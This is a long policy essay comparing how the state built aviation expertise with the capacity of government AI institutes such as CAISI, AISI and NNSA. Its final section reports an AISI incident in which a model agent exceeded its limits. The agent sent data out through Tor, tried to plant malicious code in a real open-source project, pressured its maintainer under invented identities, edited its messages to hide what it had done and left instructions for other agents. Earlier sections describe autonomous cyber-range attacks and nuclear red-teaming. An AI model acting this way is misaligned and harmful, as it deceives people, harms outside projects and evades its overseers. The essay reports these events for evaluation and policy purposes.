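One g is the acceleration due to gravity. In a 9 g turn, the wings carry nine times the aircraft's weight. A fighter built for 9 g is already at 1 g in level flight, so reaching its limit adds 8 g. The pilot had to pull with at least 30 pounds of force to get there, or nearly 4 pounds for each added g. A fighter designer therefore had to aim for about 4 to 6 pounds per g. Ten years earlier, the designer would have been told only that the controls should not be too heavy or too light.

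For rolling, Gilruth's requirement was

pb/2V ≥ 0.07

where p is the fastest roll the pilot can produce, in radians per second, b is the wingspan in feet and V is the true airspeed in feet per second. The ratio is the angle of the corkscrew path that a wingtip traces through the air. At 300 feet per second, about 205 miles an hour, a fighter with a 40-foot span must be able to roll at 1.05 radians, or 60 degrees, per second. A bomber with a 150-foot span needs only about 16 degrees per second. The figure of 0.07 came from pilots' opinions of some 20 aircraft, all of whom judged the control inadequate when the ratio was lower.

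NACA published the requirements in 1943. In *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990), Vincenti dates the start of the work to 1918, 25 years earlier. He divides the learning into seven interacting elements, which the blog post *Epistemology In Engineering Learning* (2013) quotes in full. One is the gradual growth of pilots' opinions about what they wanted, which no laboratory could have sped up much. Others are the instruments, the measurement of a cross-section of aircraft, and the final assessment of those measurements against what pilots had said.

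Each group contributed something the others lacked. The state provided instruments, test pilots and many aircraft from competing manufacturers. Only pilots could say whether an aircraft was pleasant or dangerous to fly. A manufacturer commissioned the first list of requirements, and manufacturers' engineers sometimes understood a fault better than NACA did. For example, many aircraft of the period swung continuously from side to side in level flight, and researchers suggested several causes. According to NASA, George Schairer of Boeing was the first to correctly trace the problem to the way the rudder floated in the airflow.

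Access to many different designs was probably the state's greatest advantage. Douglas could pay a consultant to write requirements, but it could not easily borrow and measure its rivals' aircraft. NACA and the navy also tried the opposite method, fitting a single bomber, the Brewster XSBA-1, with a series of different tails. The work took until 1946, when the aircraft was already obsolete, and Phillips thought it yielded much less knowledge than testing many existing designs.

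The requirements lasted because the armed services and manufacturers adopted Gilruth's method, and the US military later issued its own flying-qualities specifications. For the 1969 version, engineers met people from nearly every civilian and government organisation concerned, according to the Air Force Flight Dynamics Laboratory's *Background Information and User Guide*.

In late 1944, delegates from more than 50 states agreed the Chicago Convention. It requires states to recognise one another's airworthiness certificates if the rules behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards, so each state has a direct interest in what the others' experts know. Warner became the first president of the ICAO Council. By then he had worked for a manufacturer, a state research body and a regulator, a career that few people in a country without an aircraft industry could have had.

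### How the state kept its knowledge current

Aircraft changed so quickly that the government had to keep learning. NACA had wind tunnels to test models before risking a pilot, but the tunnels gave poor results close to the speed of sound. One response was the X-1, a research aircraft built by the Bell company, which the air force pilot Chuck Yeager flew faster than sound in 1947. Engineers from NACA's Langley laboratory planned the flights and installed the measuring instruments, according to NASA's *The Transonic Wind Tunnel and the NACA Technical Culture*. Government engineers therefore helped design the experiment and had the data, even though a private company had built the aircraft.

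The laboratory also studied problems with aircraft that the military had bought for ordinary use. At the start of the Second World War, Phillips saw Curtiss P-40 fighters swing violently round on the ground as they landed outside his office. Tests showed that one wing lost lift before the other when the aircraft touched down on all three wheels. Lengthening the tail-wheel strut fixed the problem. During the war, NACA staff passed such findings to manufacturers through conferences and preliminary reports, without waiting for formal publication.

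Some of the most useful knowledge was never published, so a government that bought only the published reports would not have had it. Phillips's first job at Langley was to analyse tests of a training aircraft, the BT-9B, that rolled over without warning when it stalled. The results were too complicated for a neat conclusion, so NACA did not publish them. Phillips kept a draft and found it useful for years when questions about stalling came up.

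Accident investigation gave officials a different kind of evidence. In 1940, President Roosevelt divided responsibility for civil aviation between two agencies and gave the Civil Aeronautics Board both accident investigation and safety rule-making. The board was also asking manufacturers to lend aircraft to Gilruth's programme, so it could learn from a crash, arrange for NACA to measure that type of aircraft and change the rules.

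This arrangement had a weakness, because the engineers who measured aircraft and the officials who certified them worked for different organisations. Flying-qualities studies at Langley continued until 1958, when NACA became NASA and the laboratory turned to space. That year Congress also created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. The FAA could read NACA's reports but had no guarantee that NACA's staff would come to work for it.

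### How designees began

By then the regulators were already borrowing staff from the companies. The FAA's chronology of delegation starts in 1927, when the government authorised 50 doctors to examine pilots. Congress provided for private participation in aircraft certification in 1938, and in 1940 the government appointed the first designated engineering representatives, who check aircraft designs. In 1956 the government began to authorise whole companies as well as individuals.

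Officials justified delegation by saying that designees worked faster and cost the government less than its own staff, and that the industry was growing faster than the regulator could recruit. The system began when NACA was near the height of its powers, so it is hard to attribute delegation simply to the state never having learned about aircraft. In 1973 Congressman Jack Brooks complained that "the regulated are regulating themselves". The head of the accident investigation board replied that the problems it had seen generally came from how officials ran the system, not from delegation itself.

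Delegation then grew much faster than the FAA's certification staff. Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees under the agency's two main certification branches rose by 330 percent, while its certification staff grew by 31 percent. The ratio rose from about three designees per official to 11. In 1993, congressional auditors estimated that designees carried out 90 to 95 percent of certification activities. John Downer, a sociologist of technology, collected these figures in *Watching the Watchmaker* (2009).

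### Judging the engineer instead of the aircraft

Downer thinks no budget could have prevented this dependence. His first example is a seemingly simple test of whether a jet engine can survive hitting a bird. Engineers run the engine at high speed and fire dead birds into it from a cannon. The FAA specifies a bird speed of 200 knots. The pilots' union argued that the test should be faster because aircraft may fly at 250 knots at low altitude. The FAA replied that the slower bird is the harder test, because the fan blade cuts off a heavier slice of it and suffers more stress. Which of them is right depends on how a particular blade bends and breaks, and experts disagree about that too.

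On this view, every rule leaves judgements of this kind to the person applying it. Good judgement depends on tacit knowledge of the particular design, which a regulator's staff lack because they have not worked on it. They therefore have to rely on the manufacturer's engineers, but they can still decide which engineers are competent and honest enough to trust. Downer calls this "second-order" regulation, in which the FAA appears to assess aeroplanes but mainly assesses the people who vouch for them.

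If he is right, an official on an ICAO panel may be unable to say whether a proposed limit on engine stress is correct, but may know which company's engineers have been reliable. That knowledge would be useful to a committee but hard to write into a standard.

Downer's own figures give some reason to doubt that the barrier is as fixed as he suggests. When the FAA certified the Boeing 747-400 in the late 1980s, the branches responsible for advanced computer systems delegated an estimated 75 to 95 percent of test plans. The FAA delegated least in familiar fields such as aircraft structures. If officials could judge structures better than software, their ignorance varied with their experience, and more experience might have reduced it.

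The FAA identified 23 technical areas in which it needed its own specialists, but it authorised only 11 posts and filled eight. In 2004 auditors looked at the training records of 90 certification engineers and found that 43 percent had received little or no technical training directly relevant to certification. Downer reads the FAA's emphasis on management courses as a sign that its real work is judging people, but it could equally be a sign that the agency had neglected its engineers. These records don't show which reading is right, because the FAA never employed all the specialists it had said it needed.

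Gilruth's work also counts against the theory. Government engineers measured aircraft that others had designed and learned things the designers did not know, without having to build a rival aircraft industry first. Downer's argument is much stronger for flight computers than for ailerons, though, because a fighter of 1941 had no software and its pilot could feel most of its faults through the stick.

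Judging people also takes technical knowledge. An official who cannot follow an argument between two engineers will tend to trust the one with the better reputation or manner. Downer accepts that regulators need enough understanding to talk to specialists and recognise when they agree with each other. He also acknowledges the problem of deciding who counts as a specialist. Campaigners for smoke hoods and backward-facing seats have struggled to be heard by experts who define a safe aircraft as one that does not crash.

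Companies have a strong interest in avoiding crashes, and this is the usual defence of designees. After several accidents in the 1970s and 1980s, airlines cancelled options on the DC-10, and its manufacturer eventually had to merge with Boeing. But a manufacturer's survival may also depend on certifying a new aircraft on time. The Boeing 737 MAX accidents later made the conflict between these two interests notorious.

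In a later paper, *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), Downer argued that the reliability of jetliners can be known, but not that of reactors. Aircraft designers change proven designs cautiously, and large fleets of similar aircraft give them a long record of failures to learn from. Regulators' confidence in a new airliner therefore rests heavily on the record of those already flying. This helps explain how flying remained very safe while the FAA depended so much on manufacturers. An industry whose products change too fast to build up a comparable record could gain less by copying the use of designees alone.

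### What catching up took

Aviation is the nearest precedent for a state acquiring expertise that began in private hands. It supports the view that later investment can make up for private origin, but the process was slow. NACA published its flying-qualities requirements 40 years after the Wrights' first flight and 28 years after Congress founded the agency.

The military mattered as a customer at almost every stage. It bought the first aircraft, trained officers to fly them and later lent Gilruth most of the aircraft he tested. Civil demand might have produced something similar more slowly, since an airliner project prompted the first list of requirements and private companies eventually lent aircraft. But a regulator with no fleet would have had to ask each manufacturer for access, and the manufacturer could have refused. Once the army owned an aeroplane, NACA could install its own instruments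 and fly it for as long as the engineers needed.

Companies also had reasons to cooperate. They wanted federal regulation in 1926 because it would reassure passengers, and they wanted NACA's data because it helped them build better aircraft. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) presents industry-led safety work in aviation as a model for AI companies. In the flying-qualities case, a public laboratory could check the results of such cooperation. A government hoping to repeat this with AI would need comparable access to the companies' models, and staff who knew what to measure.

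## Where frontier AI knowledge was made and who holds it now

Governments paid for much of the early research behind frontier AI, mostly through grants to universities. In the late 1950s the US Office of Naval Research funded Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. From the early 1960s the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, funded AI laboratories at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, although most of that money went to programs that reasoned with explicit rules.

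Neural networks later fell out of favour, and Canada did much to keep research on them going. Geoffrey Hinton moved to the University of Toronto in 1987 with support from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which receives federal money. In 2004 the institute started a programme for the small group of researchers who still thought the method would work. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. They had trained their network on two graphics cards made for video games, using pictures that other university researchers had collected and labelled. Google bought the three men's company in 2013.

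The basic ideas of AI came from research that the American and Canadian governments funded, rather than from private companies. But these governments did not employ most of the people who understood the field, and a grant gives a government much less lasting control over knowledge than owning a laboratory does. The Atomic Energy Commission owned its reactor sites, and the knowledge stayed there when a contractor left. A grant pays for a professor and some students, who publish their results and can then work for anyone.

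*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that the share of new AI PhD graduates who took jobs in industry rose from about 21 percent in 2004 to about 70 percent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

### What companies learned by building

In 2017 Google researchers openly published the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. But over the next few years, the leading work became an industrial operation, and much of what people learned from it stayed inside the companies.

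Very large training runs are the clearest case. During a run, thousands of chips adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until it predicts text well. Some leading models have trained for more than 100 days on tens of trillions of tokens, or fragments of words, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual statistical review from Stanford University's HAI institute. Hardware fails during a run of that length, and a mistake can waste weeks of computing. Engineers who have been through several runs learn to spot trouble early.

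The work before and after the run requires other skills. Staff first choose the text, code and images, remove duplicates and rubbish, and decide how much of each kind to include. After the first stage of training, the model can continue a piece of text but is not very useful as an assistant. More training, in which people or other models grade its answers, teaches it to follow instructions, work through problems and refuse dangerous requests. Once the model is on sale, the company sees how customers use it and which safeguards fail. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has around a billion users, and no public body has comparable knowledge of how people use these systems.

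The general methods are mostly public. OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published early work on training models from human preferences and on how performance improves with size, data and computing. Companies began keeping the details secret as their products became valuable. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size and the sources of its training text, but the company's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave neither, citing competition and safety.

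Developers now commonly withhold details of how they train their models. Of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted for 2025, 80 were released without their training code and only four with open-source code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not disclose the parameter count, the amount of training data or the training time for several of the largest models. Outsiders can still estimate how much computing a model needed, for example from the hardware its developer used.

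A legislature could order companies to hand over many of these facts. It would have more trouble obtaining tacit knowledge, such as an engineer's sense of why a training run has become unstable or which of fifty small changes is worth trying. Much of this knowledge probably comes from failed experiments that nobody wrote up, and there may be many of these. In *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on the industry, estimates that most of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, not to the final training of its models.

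Open projects give governments another way to learn. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the data and code for its OLMo models. One of them, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4 but performs about as well on several tests. Stanford HAI attributes this to careful selection and cleaning of the data. A government scientist can study every step of that work. OLMo is less helpful for learning how to manage the largest training runs or what happens when hundreds of millions of people use a model.

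### Counting models and people

The 95 notable models come from a selective list that Epoch AI's staff compile by hand. A model can qualify because it advanced the state of the art, has historical significance or attracted many citations. Companies produced 87 of the models (91.6 percent), companies and universities together produced five, a university alone produced one, and other kinds of organisation produced two. The count has no separate category for government.

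It also shows how few countries have anyone who does this work. Developers in the United States released 50 of the models, China 30 and South Korea five, while Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong had one each. If an AI standards committee had 62 member states, like the IAEA's transport committee, most would be countries where neither the government nor any company had recently built a notable model. They would depend on foreign companies, as most of ICAO's members depend on foreign aircraft manufacturers.

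In 2024, 288 new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada (63 percent) took jobs in industry, 145 (32 percent) in universities and nine (2 percent) in government, according to Stanford HAI. The rest were self-employed, unemployed or doing something else. Government's share was below 5 percent every year from 2010 to 2024.

But industry's share of new PhDs peaked at 77 percent in 2022, when only 79 chose universities. Over the next two years, the number going to universities nearly doubled, while the number going to industry hardly changed. Universities generally pay much less than AI companies, so many specialists must be willing to give up money for other things, such as the freedom to publish or to choose their own research. Low pay alone therefore can't explain why governments attracted only nine.

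### Who has the computers

Government laboratories used to run many of the leading supercomputers. Summit, one of the most powerful of the late 2010s, was at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Private companies had 40 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity in 2019 and 80 percent in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Public capacity grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, but private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7. The data cover only 10 to 20 percent of the world total, although Pilz and Rahman, who worked on them, believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

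A different count, based on chip sales, measures ownership. Epoch AI reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The figures convert each chip into an equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, based on arithmetic speed. National laboratories fall into a mixed "Other" group, so their share is unknown. According to Epoch AI's notes on the data, "sovereign AI" projects backed by governments outside the United States made up about 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies appear to own most of them too.

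Owning chips is different from using them. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rent nearly all of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI therefore made separate estimates of how much each leading developer was using in December 2025:

| Developer | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
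| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together, these five developers probably use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A government with enough money could rent some of the rest, as OpenAI and Anthropic do.

These numbers probably overstate how far behind governments are in test capability, because testing a finished model takes far less computing than developing one. They reflect the gap in system knowledge more accurately, because company engineers learned to train models at the largest scale by doing it, and a government's engineers cannot do that without a large supply of chips.

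### What CAISI could afford

CAISI, the American AI institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research in fiscal 2026, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). The $10 million is a maximum, since the official statement accompanying the spending law reads "up to $10,000,000", according to Federal Budget IQ.

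Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, puts the pay of a high-quality AI engineer at roughly $1 million a year. The sum is simple:

$10,000,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 10 engineers

CAISI would then have nothing left for computers, managers or office space. Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsors a bill to give CAISI a legal basis, told a House hearing that it would need closer to $100 million a year. That would pay for 100 such engineers. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that his bill provides $20 million. He had proposed an amendment raising this to $100 million but withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need.

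In practice, CAISI can't pay anyone $1 million. The main federal pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025, and bonuses could raise total pay to at most $250,600 unless officials approved an exception for a critical post. Median pay for software engineers at AI companies was above $500,000, according to the America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, which relied on a website that collects salary reports. Recruits from AI companies may also have to sell most of their shares in private technology firms.

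IFP, a think tank that wants a larger CAISI, estimated that each technical employee would cost about $350,000, including overheads, if paid at the top of the main pay scale. At that rate, $10 million would cover 28 people. CAISI's actual budget is nearer $15 million because it also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. That would cover about 43 people if CAISI spent nothing on computing or outside contracts.

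IFP estimated that CAISI needs $84 million a year to do everything the White House has asked of it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The administration requested $27 million for 2027. IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million if it devoted the same fraction of its government budget to this work as Britain does.

All of these amounts are small by the industry's standards. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. At that rate, it spends the equivalent of CAISI's annual appropriation in a little over two hours. The amounts are also small by nuclear standards, since the Atomic Energy Commission had thousands of employees and its contractors had many times more.

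Thomas uses the pay gap to argue for a self-regulatory organisation, which could pay market salaries with industry's money. He concedes that Congress could in theory let an ordinary regulator do the same but thinks it never would. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wants CAISI to attract people for temporary "tours of duty" instead. A specialist fresh from a company would bring up-to-date tacit knowledge but might leave just after learning how a standards committee works. At a meeting in March 2026, NIST officials asked the agency's outside advisers how it could recruit talented AI researchers faster, according to NIST's slides (2026).

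### Expertise inside the models

Some of the skill needed to develop AI now lies in AI models, and companies own the most capable ones. Nuclear power's closest equivalent was the computer codes for simulating reactor accidents written in Idaho. These held a great deal of engineering knowledge, but they could only run the calculations an engineer set up and could not suggest the next experiment.

In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). Both figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

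Other evidence supports this. Anthropic tested whether Claude or human researchers would choose the better next step at difficult moments in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent the following April, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. People usually call this sort of judgement tacit. Anthropic also reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, started from that figure and concluded that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output at the company, though some of his colleagues disagree.

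A government can buy access to many of these models, and could use them to supply expertise it has failed to hire. This could be a large gain for an agency with 30 or 40 technical staff. Models can already do some of a tester's routine work. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the test 15 months later. But a model can only rerun what somebody has released, and most developers don't release their training code.

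People who know a subject also seem to get more out of the tools. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding tool. Users made most of the decisions about what to do and left most of the decisions about how to do it to Claude. The more a user knew about the field, the more work Claude did for each instruction. On coding tasks, though, people in every major occupation got what they wanted. This suggests that an official with little AI experience could get a working test out of Claude. But a standards committee needs members who can decide which test would reveal a danger, and that is harder.

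Dependence on the supplier is the more serious problem. A regulator who uses a company's model to examine that company's products is much like an aviation official who relies on a manufacturer's engineers. Checking with a competitor's model would help, provided the two models didn't miss the same problems. The company can also decide who gets access and when. IFP reports that weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model capable of large-scale cyberattacks, the federal agency that protects critical infrastructure from such attacks still could not use it.

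Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid part of this problem because a government can run them on its own machines. In October 2026, the best of them trailed the leading closed models by six to seven months on Epoch AI's measure of hacking ability, which is close enough for a lot of testing work. But the best open-weight model on that measure came from Z.ai, a Chinese company, and a Western security agency might hesitate to rely on it.

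Cost may matter more in future, because a government institute may need to spend a much larger share of its money on running models if they keep taking over research work. Epoch AI estimates that the value of the coding tools OpenAI's researchers use has recently been doubling about every month. Under IFP's plan for CAISI, the computing budget would be only 8 percent of the budget for staff and overheads.

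### Expertise that does not appear in the counts

A few very good specialists can achieve a lot, and a headcount doesn't measure differences in skill. NACA's laboratory at Langley Field started with a tiny staff but worked out what makes an aircraft safe to fly, partly because it could borrow the aircraft it needed. Ten excellent engineers at CAISI with full access to companies' models might contribute more to a committee than 100 without that access.

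The doctorate figures record only a graduate's first job, and they leave out the many engineers who never took a doctorate. Someone who trains models at a company for five years and then joins a government institute still counts as an industry recruit, yet brings the tacit knowledge governments find hardest to get. But people who leave a company fall behind, and this may happen quickly because the field changes every few months.

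The public figures also leave out secret government work. According to NIST, CAISI leads a task force on AI and national security whose members include the National Security Agency and the departments of energy, defence and homeland security, but the figures do not show how many AI specialists these bodies employ. Their capacity seems limited, at least in equipment. America First Policy Institute reports that shortages of computers cleared for classified work have delayed or ended federal AI projects.

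## What government AI institutes have contributed so far

Three public bodies have published enough about their work on advanced models to show what a government can contribute. They are AISI in Britain, CAISI in the United States, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that maintains American nuclear weapons. All three are probably among the best equipped of their kind, and they chose most of their own tests and helped decide which results to publish. Their record is therefore likely to overstate what most governments can contribute.

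### Breaking into a simulated company

The AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by having them attack simulated computer networks, which it calls cyber ranges. One of these, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But AISI had defended that network only weakly and had planted a route through it.

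AISI then spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, with no planted route. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helped review the design. The network has separate Windows domains for office work, administration and research, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Its defences include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines.

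Each model began on an attacker's computer connected to this network, with no login details for the company's domains. Its goal was to obtain the password hash, a scrambled form of the password, of the main administrator account in the research domain. AISI gave the model this goal and no further help. For the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), staff tried three OpenAI models:

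| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The quickest success, by GPT-6.2 Astra, took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network's defences, tested them by experiment, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

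GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, but this still leaves some doubt about how reliable it is. If its true success rate were p, the chance of twelve successes in twelve independent runs would be p¹², which is less than 5 percent when p is below about 0.78. AISI can therefore be fairly confident that the model would succeed at least 78 percent of the time on this network under the same conditions.

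Those conditions were easier than a real attacker would face at a well-run company. AISI had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards. No security staff were watching the network, and the machines lacked recent security updates. AISI had also disabled a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it worked badly on the simulated machines. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. A misconfigured router also let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the company, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into an outer machine.

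The models might have performed better with a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human partner, so AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling". That description is reasonable for the models' abilities on this network, but a real company's security team might notice the attack and stop it.

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level on the company's scale. AISI tested a pre-release version from 10 to 13 November to check this rating, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), and concluded that the results supported it. But OpenAI had already said that its model was dangerous, and a committee has more need of an independent test when a manufacturer says its product is safe. Zero Energy also did not test whether OpenAI's safeguards worked.

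AISI needed people who knew how to build and defend a corporate network, and some of them came from a private firm. It did not need to know how OpenAI had trained the model, just as NACA did not need to have designed the aircraft it measured.

### Comparing a Chinese model with its rivals

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI (2026) and AISI released a joint preliminary assessment on 23 July and updated it in August. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model or control who runs it, so a warning is most useful before publication.

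One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into a working attack, progressing from crashing V8 to running any code the attacker chooses. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, which in June had been the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, which the most capable models reached on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

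The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable models had finished it six and seven times. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

CAISI and AISI could run only some of their usual tests because of how they had to host the model. They based their estimate of its overall hacking ability only on ExploitBench, so it was less certain than their estimates for other models. Neither The Last Ones nor Zero Energy had active defenders.

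The comparison was useful partly because it covered several companies' products. The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, and a company has little reason to lend such a version to a competitor. CAISI has also compared Chinese and American models on a broader range of abilities. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

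Governments that do no testing of their own can use these results. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) drew on AISI's April test of Claude Mythos Preview when it advised Australian organisations about the new models. A standards committee could similarly rely on two or three members that ran good tests and published the results, even if most members had no laboratory.

### Recognising dangerous nuclear questions

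NNSA contributed knowledge of nuclear hazards that a private company could not lawfully have collected itself. In April 2024 its staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet by trying to make it reveal information that could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that they worked in a top-secret computing environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model.

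After a year of this testing, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. They used it to build a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations into categories. Anthropic announced the classifier in August 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported.

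NNSA could not reveal its secrets and Anthropic did not want to reveal its users' conversations, so they agreed to test the classifier on invented examples. NNSA supplied sample questions, which Anthropic used to generate more than 300 test prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier, and NNSA checked whether it had labelled them correctly. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the process.

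Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* reports that the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the dangerous prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2 percent correctly. These figures make it possible to work out roughly what share of the prompts were dangerous, since every error was a dangerous prompt that the classifier missed:

(1 − 0.962) ÷ (1 − 0.948) ≈ 0.73

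If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that makes no mistakes on 80 harmless prompts could still have a false-alarm rate of nearly 4 percent. That would be a serious problem in ordinary use, because very few people ask a chatbot about building nuclear weapons. If one conversation in 10,000 is dangerous and the false-alarm rate is 1 percent, then in a million conversations the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 others.

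Anthropic found false alarms when it tried the classifier on a portion of its real traffic. News from the Middle East had prompted people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of these harmless conversations. A second system, which summarises groups of flagged conversations, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught dangerous questions from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

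NNSA knew which questions were worrying, and Anthropic knew how to turn that knowledge into software that could check conversations as they happened. A standards committee could describe this method in general terms and recommend it to other developers. Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could work with NNSA too.

### Where governments know more, and where they don't

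The nuclear work fits a pattern in which governments contribute most on old hazards that states have studied in secret. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) makes a similar point, crediting the US government with "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate". It cites access to classified intelligence, secure computers, an ability to work with other countries, and expertise in cybersecurity and in defence against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but not knowledge of how AI models work.

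OpenAI had an interest in praising the government's expertise, because it wanted one federal system to replace state laws on the same risks. Under that system, CAISI would evaluate models but could not block their release, and companies could go ahead without it if it missed a deadline. Still, NNSA's work with Anthropic supports OpenAI's argument on nuclear weapons.

Cybersecurity fits the pattern less well. Intelligence agencies know things about foreign hackers that companies do not, but private firms and universities also have a great deal of expertise. SpecterOps helped to build the hardest cyber range used by the AI Security Institute (AISI), and ExploitBench came from a university. The institutes often contributed by organising a fair comparison. They have also applied the models to defence. In a two-week exercise, AISI staff used several frontier models to look for faults in a test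 copy of the institute's own research platform, then fixed several real problems.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has also published work on how models behave, where the pattern would lead us to expect the least. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cyber test that went wrong. Staff were comparing two cyber ranges by running seven models on them, 122 times in total. They had given the models internet access to download tools and had turned off the developers' filters against hacking. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving one of the test machines through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

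An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to press one of them to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the change. The agent also left public instructions for other agents working on the same task, and some later agents found and used them.

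AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert. It later identified 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs and found no resulting harm outside the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21 percent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3 percent). This comparison is weaker than it looks because some agents were following instructions left by earlier ones, so the runs were not independent.

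AISI accepted some of the blame. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions had led the agent to believe it could solve the task only by going beyond its limits. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, and AISI had no system to monitor them as they worked. But some agents behaved this way even when their instructions were correct.

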